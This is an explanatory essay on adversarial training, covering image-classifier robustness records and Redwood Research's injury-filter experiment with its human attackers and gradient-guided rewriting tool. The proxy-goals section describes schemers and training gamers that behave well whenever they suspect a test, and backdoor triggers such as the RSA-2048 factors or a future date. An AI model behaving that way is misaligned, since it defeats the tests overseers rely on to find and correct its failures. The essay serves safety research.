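# Adversarial training's record at eliminating rare failures, and what it implies for hidden proxy goals

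## Adversarial training and the problem of rare failures

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. An attacker (a person, a program or another model) searches for inputs that make a trained system fail, and the developers then train the system on those inputs. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. Researchers have since applied the method to text filters, Go-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

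Whether training against an attacker can eliminate a system's rare failures hardly matters for many uses, because an occasional error does little harm, but for others it matters a great deal. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that judges one at-fault crash to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a car that causes more than one crash per 100 million miles is not worth putting on the road, however well it drives the rest of the time. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call the general aim high-stakes reliability, meaning that a system avoids even a single catastrophic failure while in use.

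### The training loop and its objective

Developers ordinarily train a model to do well on average. They collect examples, each an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, and define a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. They then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the examples come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A rare failure barely changes the average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs and a loss of 10 on the remaining one. Fixing that failure completely would lower the average from about 0.101 to 0.1. A 1 percent improvement on all the other inputs would lower it by about the same amount, so minimizing the average does not prioritize either change. Often the bad input is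 not in the training data, and then fixing the failure does not lower the training loss at all.

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss the attacker can produce from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

The set $S(x)$ contains the inputs that the attacker may substitute for $x$. For a photograph, it might be every picture that differs from the original by a tiny amount at each pixel, so that the correct answer stays the same. For a text filter, it might be anything a person could write, and then someone has to work out the correct answer for each substitute. The objective takes the worst case around each example and then averages over examples. It becomes the worst case over all inputs only if $S(x)$ contains every possible input.

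For a large network and a rich set of inputs, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the attacker supplies the best approximation available. Training then proceeds in a loop. Developers train a first version on ordinary data, and the attacker looks for inputs that make it fail. A judge labels these inputs to confirm that the failures are real. Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to decide whether a passage of fiction described an injury, while in the simulated driving of Uesato and colleagues the simulator detected whether the car had hit a wall. The developers add the labeled inputs to the training data and retrain, and the attacker starts again on the new version. They repeat the process because a model can learn to handle the cases it has seen but keep the weakness that made it fail on them.

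In the setting that Ziegler and colleagues describe, the judge is reliable but too expensive to check every output after training. People can examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards. The retrained model therefore has to respond correctly to inputs that no judge will see.

The weak point of adversarial training is the search for failures. If the attacker misses a failure, the system is not retrained on it and may well keep it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes the consequences. Users may come across inputs that the attacker never considered, or may deliberately search for failures with more resources than the developers had. An intelligent system might also behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training, in which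 case more searching of the same sort may not help.

### Three measures of failure

A report that adversarial training "worked" can rest on any of three measurements, and they do not always move together.

The random failure rate is how often the system fails on inputs from its ordinary distribution, when nobody is trying to make it fail. The attack success rate for static attacks is the share of a fixed collection of attacks, such as inputs that caused failures in earlier rounds, that still succeed. These attacks are static because nobody adjusts them to the system under test. A third measure is the effort needed to find a new failure, in minutes of human labor, queries or computing time, for an attacker who can study the current version and adapt to it.

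Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared random testing with adversarial search on the same systems. One of these systems was a simulated humanoid body that had to stay on its feet from a given starting posture. They trained five such agents, which fell once in 60,000 to 180,000 episodes under random testing, with a median of 110,000. The researchers then built a learned adversary. The finished agents fell too rarely to learn from, so they trained a predictor on the records of earlier versions of each agent, which had fallen more often. The adversary drew a batch of ordinary starting postures, ran the agent from the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. It needed a median of 33 episodes. This took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. The agent could have met every posture the adversary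 tried in ordinary use, so the low random failure rate and the adversary's quick success apply to the same range of situations.

Their driving agents show how a fixed set of attacks can mislead. These agents had already undergone a form of adversarial training. Of the tracks on which they had crashed during training, fewer than twenty could come from the ordinary distribution, and the agents no longer crashed on any of those. A test using only those tracks would have found no failures. Yet the median agent still crashed about once in 1,000 random episodes, and the learned adversary found a crash in about five episodes. Replaying old failures worked better on the humanoid, where it usually beat random testing by a wide margin, but one of the five agents no longer fell from any of the old postures and still fell from others.

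Resistance to attack can also improve without a measured change in the error rate on random inputs. After three rounds of attack and retraining on the injury classifier of Ziegler and colleagues, contractors with a software aid took 26 minutes to get a new injury past it, up from 13. On random test passages, it missed two or three injuries out of 2,447 before, during and after the retraining. Those counts are too small to reveal even a halving of the random error rate, so the effect on ordinary errors is unknown.

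The most useful measure depends on who supplies the inputs. If users are careless but not hostile, the random failure rate is closest to what a developer wants to know, provided that the tests resemble actual use. If people are trying to break the system, the difficulty of finding a new failure is a better guide, because anyone who finds a working attack can repeat it and share it. Success against a fixed set takes the least effort to measure but, judging by the driving agents, is also the easiest of the three to overinterpret.

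### The arithmetic of rarity

Random testing that finds no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent random trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ for small $p$. That chance drops to 5 percent when $pn$ is about 3 ($\ln 20 \approx 2.996$). So after $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

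Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below one in a thousand, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million. Uesato and colleagues say that showing a rate below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ trials, so their hypothetical car company needs at least 100 million miles of test driving. But a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a crash, and 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million miles.

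The same calculation applies at laboratory scale to the humanoid agents, which were trained for just under 300,000 episodes. If an agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, a random test of 300,000 episodes has about a 6.5 percent chance of recording no falls. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall must therefore run more episodes than training took. Rare failures also make it harder to choose between systems. When the researchers compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had no recorded falls in random testing, so the results gave no basis for ranking those 36.

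Heavy use turns small rates back into large numbers. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will produce about 100 failures in a million. Where a single failure is what matters, the quantity to look at is the chance of at least one in $N$ uses:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 1,000 uses, 63 percent over 10,000, and more than 99.99 percent over 100,000.

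Together, the two calculations show that ruling out rare failures takes a great deal of testing. Three million clean trials allow a failure rate as high as one in a million, and at that rate a million uses carry a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. To bring the chance below 1 percent, the rate must be under about one in 100 million. Showing that by random testing takes some 300 million clean trials, or 300 for every use the developers expect. A Bayesian calculation gives a lower risk for the same number of trials. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then updates on $n$ clean trials. The chance of at least one failure in $m$ later uses is then $m/(m+n+1)$, which is 25 percent for a million uses after three million clean trials. Both calculations assume that the later uses resemble the trials,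 which is a strong assumption for a system used by the public.

Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to estimate the failure rate with fewer tests, through a technique called importance sampling. They tested dangerous-looking postures more often than they would normally occur, then gave each fall less weight to compensate. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95 percent reliability, took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. This reduction depends on their stated assumption that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails.

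ARC would like to go further and estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example of one. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating the probability of an output property when that probability is too small for sampling to detect. ARC gives the hypothetical example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once. If each is independently active one time in 100, the chance that all 20 are active is $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to detect by sampling. This was still a goal when ARC described it, and its new methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

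### Proxy goals

The humanoid falls because it cannot keep its balance from certain postures. A system can also fail because it has learned the wrong goal and pursues it competently. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a simple example. Developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold things in the training environment, and the agent learns to collect gold things in general. In a new environment where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than the coins, it goes for the cupcakes.

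"Collect anything gold" is a proxy goal in this example because it calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in some other situations. A room with both coins and gold cupcakes is a distinguishing situation. In rooms without gold cupcakes, an agent with the proxy goal behaves the same way and earns the same reward as an agent with the intended goal, so training has nothing to correct. An occasional cupcake doesn't change much. If one training room in 100,000 contained cupcakes, and the agent lost its whole reward there, its average reward would fall by 0.001%.

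Failures are rare in this example because the training rooms rarely put a cupcake within easy reach. When one is within easy reach, the agent may fail every time. If the agent is moved to a shop full of gilded pastry, its failure rate could rise from nearly zero to nearly one, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The $3/n$ bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the distribution from which the tester drew the trials. Importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues use it, also has trouble if no training room held a cupcake, because the records of earlier versions then contain no failures of this kind for a predictor to learn from.

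An attacker who thinks of gold cupcakes can expose the proxy in a single episode, and the developers can then retrain the agent in rooms that contain them. The agent may learn from this that only coins count, or it may learn to collect anything gold except cupcakes. It would behave the same way in both cases until it encountered some other gold object, such as a ring.

All of this assumes that the agent simply pursues its proxy. It wants gold things and takes them when it sees them, with no view about what its developers would prefer. Carlsmith distinguishes such agents from training gamers, which understand the process that trains them (he calls this situational awareness) and try to score well in it. A training gamer might value reward for its own sake, or it might want something else and score well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith calls the second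 kind schemers. He adds that actual models may well mix these motives.

This difference determines what an attacker's test can reveal. When offered a coin and a cupcake during training, the plain gold-seeker takes the cupcake, and the developers can train on that failure. A training gamer has the same taste for gold but takes the coin because it knows that coins earn the reward. It recognizes the test, or at least knows what the reward depends on, so the developers have no failure to train on. To expose the failure, an attacker would have to offer it a cupcake in circumstances it believes are real.

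### Christiano's proposal

The use of adversarial training against failures of this second kind goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. In 2018 he argued that good average performance would not make powerful systems safe, since a system might do irreversible damage in one rare or novel situation. He proposed training an adversary to search for inputs that would cause a catastrophe, then training the system on those inputs. He accepted that the system might still make mistakes. He worried less about a model that blunders on an unfamiliar input than about one that stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, and he thought it might be possible to rule out the latter even in the worst case.

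Christiano acknowledged the objection that developers will miss some failures however hard they search. He offered a toy model in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the 25th about a year and the 30th about 34 years. Meanwhile, the world is far more varied than any training process and keeps producing situations that nobody tried.

Some failures cannot be found by any search for concrete inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's proposal, uses his example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes and whose factors nobody had published. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contained those factors. Checking a proposed factorization is easy, but nobody was able to produce one, so no adversary could trigger the bad behavior in training. Someone might later publish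 the factors, however, and the model would then encounter them in use. A date could be almost as effective a trigger, if the model misbehaved only on text from some future year.

Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. For example, it could give the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" even if nobody can write that input out. He set two conditions on the descriptions. First, it must remain easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, which excludes a description such as "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone". Second, if there is a description on which the model does behave unacceptably, it must be easy for the adversary to find one. Honest mistakes count as acceptable.

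Hubinger turned this into a training penalty with two factors: the probability that a situation fitting the description arises in deployment, and the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. The penalty is therefore small for a vague or fanciful threat and large for a likely one. The second factor is hard to estimate because it requires judging how the model would act on inputs that nobody can run. Hubinger assigned that job to a stronger version of the model itself, with tools for inspecting the model's internals, and he expected the scheme to depend heavily on how well those tools work on a model that is trying to deceive them.

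## Image classifiers trained against small perturbations

Image classifiers provide the longest record of adversarial training, and the most exact one, because a computer can check whether a failure has occurred. The attacker takes a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$ and adds a small change $\delta$ to its pixels. The attack succeeds if the network $f$ then gives a wrong label, and no pixel value has moved by more than a limit $\epsilon$:

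$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single value.

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual limit is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each number by up to 8, or about 3 percent of the scale. People often cannot see the difference.

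A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the network mislabel more images, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

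### Training with the attack in the loop

The standard method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. For each training image, the attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta; x^t, y))\big)$$

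For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. If a value leaves the permitted range, the projection $\Pi$ puts it back at the edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. They then updated the network on the altered images, with the original labels, and attacked the updated network on the next batch.

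The resulting network correctly labeled 87.3% of ordinary test images, and 45.8% when the images were perturbed by a 20-step version of the attack. An undefended network listed on the public leaderboard RobustBench scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack.

The attack used in training had to be strong. When the researchers trained with a single large step instead of several small ones, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this produced but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack ended up giving every image the same label. To check whether the attack was missing much worse changes, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which the researchers took as a sign that robust networks might be within reach.

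### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a more effective attack on that network. The table gives the best entry from each year in which the record rose.

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 55.96% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 40.47% |
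| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 34.13% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 33.44% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 28.93% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' method. The 2024 entry still led in April 2026. Six years of work roughly halved the share of images that an attacker can make the classifier mislabel, and half of that gain came in the first year.

The test set has 10,000 images, so the leading network gets 2,629 wrong under attack, including 632 that it gets wrong with no attacker present. The attack causes the other 1,997 errors, which are 21 percent of the images the network would otherwise label correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is only 42.66%.

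*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has since reported a higher CIFAR-10 accuracy, 76.63%, for a network with random elements and no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks, and the network still got about 23 percent of images wrong.

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate but made ordinary errors more common. The network design that Mądry and colleagues used had an error rate of 4.8% after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. Later networks recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures this loss, uses an undefended reference network with 99.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's top entry makes about eleven times as many ordinary errors as that network. Part of the gap could come from differences in design, but a substantial gap remained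 when *VanillaBench* compared networks of the same architecture.

### What more scale would buy

The 2024 record came out of an attempt to predict how far the method could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reduces to

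$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ stays the same however large they get.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same compute, scored about one percentage point higher. The team then used more compute and reached 73.71%, with 300 million synthetic images and over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

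In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy would climb slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it suggests that much higher robustness would need better methods as well as more computing power.

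To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network had got wrong. On average, they labeled about 64% of them correctly, and their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the same photographs before the attack. Assuming they would have labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some of the altered pictures no longer showed anything recognizable, and others clearly showed an object of a different class. Using the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted.

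So part of the residual failure rate comes from the test. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The network still misclassified 1,902 images in which the correct object was recognizable, about one in five of the valid images.

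Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the picture to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended network, the resulting pictures varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of a single class vary along about 10 by the same measure. The region that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore fills so much of the space of images that almost any photograph lies close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had fewer dimensions, but even in the most robust networks the regions had far more dimensions than real photographs do. The correlation doesn't prove that the extra dimensions cause the failures, though a simplified mathematical model in the paper behaves as the explanation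 predicts.

### Defenses that failed against adaptive attacks

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defenses, and several others initially had better reported results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, sometimes unintentionally. These networks still had the same kind of weak points, but the usual gradient-based search could no longer find them.

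One such design passes each image through a cleaning step before classifying it. If the cleaning step involves operations with no usable gradient, standard gradient-based attacks fail. But the cleaned image closely resembles the original, so an attacker can run the cleaning step as usual and then calculate the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. For defenses that add randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. With techniques like these, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, reducing several to 0% accuracy.

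The network of Mądry and colleagues was among the nine, and it kept 47% accuracy. Its training had not hidden the gradient. The attacker used in training followed the same gradient that a later attacker would follow, and training lowered the loss at the points where that search ended. AutoAttack, released in 2020, reduces the method's accuracy only to 44.04% on the leaderboard, slightly below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured.

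After 2018, researchers began to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but these tests were often inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defenses it examined without new technical tools, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Some of the thirteen combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The new component had weakened the attack used during training, so the network was not trained on the inputs that a stronger attack would find.

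By 2025, later work had shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The leaderboard also shows why a standard test cannot replace a tailored one. A 2021 network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record at the time, but its score fell to 64.20% when testers added images they had prepared on a related network. Defenses of language models against jailbreaks have followed much the same course.

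### Perturbations outside the training set

All the figures so far come from attacks that stay within the limit used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from 100 classes to resist small pixel changes, then attacked them in six other ways, including simulated fog, simulated snow, warping and distortions from image compression. For each attack, they compared a network's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, and a score of 100 meant the two were equal.

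Some of the protection carried over to the six unfamiliar attacks. An undefended network averaged 14 on them, and training with a pixel limit of 4 raised this to 42. Raising the limit to 16 improved the score on the pixel attack itself from 72 to 89 but lowered the average on the unfamiliar attacks to 37.5. The best average from training on pixel changes, about 51, came from limiting their combined size instead of the change to each value. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) likewise found that training against warping could reduce resistance to other changes.

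Adding more kinds of attack to the training set helps only partly. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average performance had improved over time, but every network did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found that training on new attacks as they appear can undo earlier gains. They reduced this effect by penalizing large shifts in the network's output under attack, which raised accuracy on the worst of several known attacks by about 5 percentage points.

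### What certificates guarantee

A mathematical certificate rules out undiscovered attacks by proving that no change within some distance of an image alters the label the network gives it. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce from the permitted inputs. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, no attack within the limit can succeed. RobustBench lists a network from 2020 with such proofs for 32.24% of test images at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the network still classifies 32.64% correctly, so the proofs cover almost every image that the attacks fail to break. Its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%, half that of the leading networks.

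Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot overturn it. The certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_1$ a lower bound on the winner's share, $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bounds come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

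With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. This is a limit on the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has a length of 1.74, more than five times the certified radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than the changes people fail to notice.

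A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image, which would be certified everywhere but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified with the wrong label. A proof about pixel changes generally does not cover rotated or shifted images.

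### An attack set known in advance

Training, testing and certification on CIFAR-10 all use a predefined set of permitted changes to the images. Altered pictures keep their original labels, so no judge has to label them, although the original label no longer fitted 727 of them. The attacker can also follow a gradient from any photograph toward a failure. Despite these advantages, the best adversarially trained network still fails under attack on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

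No such list exists for most rare failures. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to evade blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The blockers' designers cannot train on an alteration that nobody has invented yet. The gold-seeking agent poses a similar difficulty. A room with a cupcake differs from a room without one by far more than 8/255 per pixel value, so an attacker confined to small perturbations of the training rooms would never produce the situation that exposes the proxy.

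## The 2022 injury classifier and its human attackers

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, attackers may change pixels only within a fixed limit. In August 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, started a project with no such limit. At Christiano's suggestion, its researchers set out to build a classifier that would filter machine-written stories and never pass a description of an injury, whatever text an attacker gave it. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described the first goal as a classifier so good that nobody could find a story opening that had a noticeable chance of leading to an injury. The team planned to offer a bounty for new failures once it knew of none remaining, but it never reached that point.

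Ziegler and colleagues built a system with two parts. A language model, the generator, takes three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A smaller model with 304 million parameters, the classifier, takes all four and estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator writes another, up to 100 times.

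The team's rules defined an injury as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to a living person or animal, including illness and death. A sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed also counted. The full instructions ran to eight pages, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blogger's account of the project. For example, they counted wounds to vampires but not to zombies.

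The team trained the first version of the classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 snippets, each containing three sentences and a continuation. About a tenth contained injuries. Contractors labeled the snippets, and the team counted "unsure" answers as injuries so that the classifier would lean toward caution.

### Setting a strict threshold

A filter that rejects every sentence would be safe but useless, so the team measured how much filtering reduced the quality of the stories. People chose the better sentence from pairs written by the filtered and unfiltered generators, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A score of 50% meant that filtering did not reduce quality. For each classifier, the researchers then lowered the threshold as far as they could while staying 95% confident that the filtered sentences would score above 48%.

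The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury. These scores were not accurate probabilities, and the filter discarded about a quarter of all harmless sentences. Even so, the sentences that passed the filter scored between 49.2% and 49.6% in a direct comparison on 5,000 story openings.

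The filter could be this strict with little loss of quality because a story can continue in many ways. Daniel Ziegler, the project's lead, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that he would expect a greater loss on tasks with fewer acceptable answers. Sentences that left the story altogether could also pass the filter. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, the opening involved a nuclear bomb, and the only continuation to pass was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

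### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. They typed a story opening and a continuation into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and they could submit any example describing an injury that scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 snippets for training. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written attacks. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them. This added 12,514 snippets, only 21% of which still described an injury. The third round added 4,904 snippets that contractors had rewritten with the help of a software tool, 62% of which described an injury.

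After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so that all the classifiers learned from the same amount of data. By the end, about 11 percent of the training snippets came from attacks.

A contractor using the tool started from a snippet that already described an injury and tried to lower the classifier's score while keeping the injury. The tool used the gradient to find the words with the most influence on the score and highlighted them in yellow. Clicking on a word opened a menu of replacements. A separate language model proposed words that would fit the sentence, and the tool sorted them by how far each would lower the score. Attacks on image classifiers use the gradient similarly, but a program can make those changes unaided, whereas here a person had to check after each substitution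 that the text still described an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues give the history of one such attack on the classifier from the first round. At 3:27 p.m., the snippet scored 67%. In it, a character said he had expected to search through more than a hundred bodies. Changing his binoculars to a rifle, along with a few other words, lowered the score to 27%, and further replacements lowered it to 6.6% by 3:42. The attacker then added a clause by hand, which raised the score to 11%, and more suggestions from the tool lowered it to 0.6%. The text still contained a hundred rotting bodies at 3:49, and a minute later the score reached 0.2%, just under that classifier's threshold.

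The team also tried and failed to train a language model to write attacks. They rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but often one classifier had simply rejected a harmless sentence by mistake, and the model kept producing similar snippets. Shlegeris had argued more generally that any method that can pick out a classifier's mistakes can also be built into the classifier, so a model that knows no more than the classifier should not be able to find its mistakes reliably. Filan objected that such an attacker could still be useful because people label the snippets it finds, which adds new information. Ziegler agreed that his team had somewhat overstated the argument.

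### Time needed to find a failure

To measure resistance to attack, the researchers had contractors try to defeat all four classifiers over 14 days. Each contractor worked on one classifier a day without knowing which it was. Other contractors checked that the successful snippets described injuries, and the researchers then divided the total time by the number of successes.

With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier (95 percent interval 12 to 14) and 26 minutes in the final one (24 to 29). In a smaller experiment without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Those estimates are less precise, but the interval for the increase is 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold, so the final classifier was almost certainly harder for these contractors to fool.

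The tool canceled out most of that gain. Attacking the final classifier with the tool took 26 minutes per failure, only six minutes longer than attacking the baseline without it. At that rate, one person could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. If each further training campaign doubled the time again, it would take twelve more campaigns to exceed 1,000 hours per failure.

The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final version fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that the remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses rather than new ones that the training had introduced.

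The failures also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten snippets that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But this comparison depends on who the attackers were. Using the same tool, a member of the research team took about an hour to get the classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies.

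A labeling mistake also makes the times harder to interpret. The contractors who checked the test snippets had no "unsure" option, so many borderline cases were labeled as injuries. The checkers disagreed on about 10 percent of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4 percent of the ordinary ones. Some of the failures behind the 26-minute average are therefore debatable, and the attackers would presumably have needed longer to find an indisputable one.

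### Misses on ordinary text

For the random failure rate, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. They contained 2,447 injuries.

| Classifier | Snippets added | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% |
| With hand-written attacks | 1,492 | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 12,514 | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% |
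| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 4,904 | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% |

The $3/n$ bound applies only when a test finds no failures. After two misses, the upper bound is about $6.3/n$, which for 2,447 injuries is 0.26%. After three misses, it is about $7.8/n$, or 0.32%. Both bounds are roughly three times the measured rates of 0.08% and 0.12%.

Chance alone can also hide a large difference between two classifiers. Suppose a classifier misses two injuries per test on average. A classifier with half that error rate would still miss two or more in 26 percent of tests, and one with double the original rate would miss two or fewer in 24 percent.

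All the classifiers were tested on the same snippets, so they can be compared snippet by snippet. Only a snippet on which two classifiers disagree can favor one of them. The classifier with three misses missed the same two injuries as the baseline and one more, so only one snippet is evidence that it is worse. If the two were equally good, that disagreement would have been just as likely to go the other way. Statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level would require at least six disagreements, even if they all favored the same classifier.

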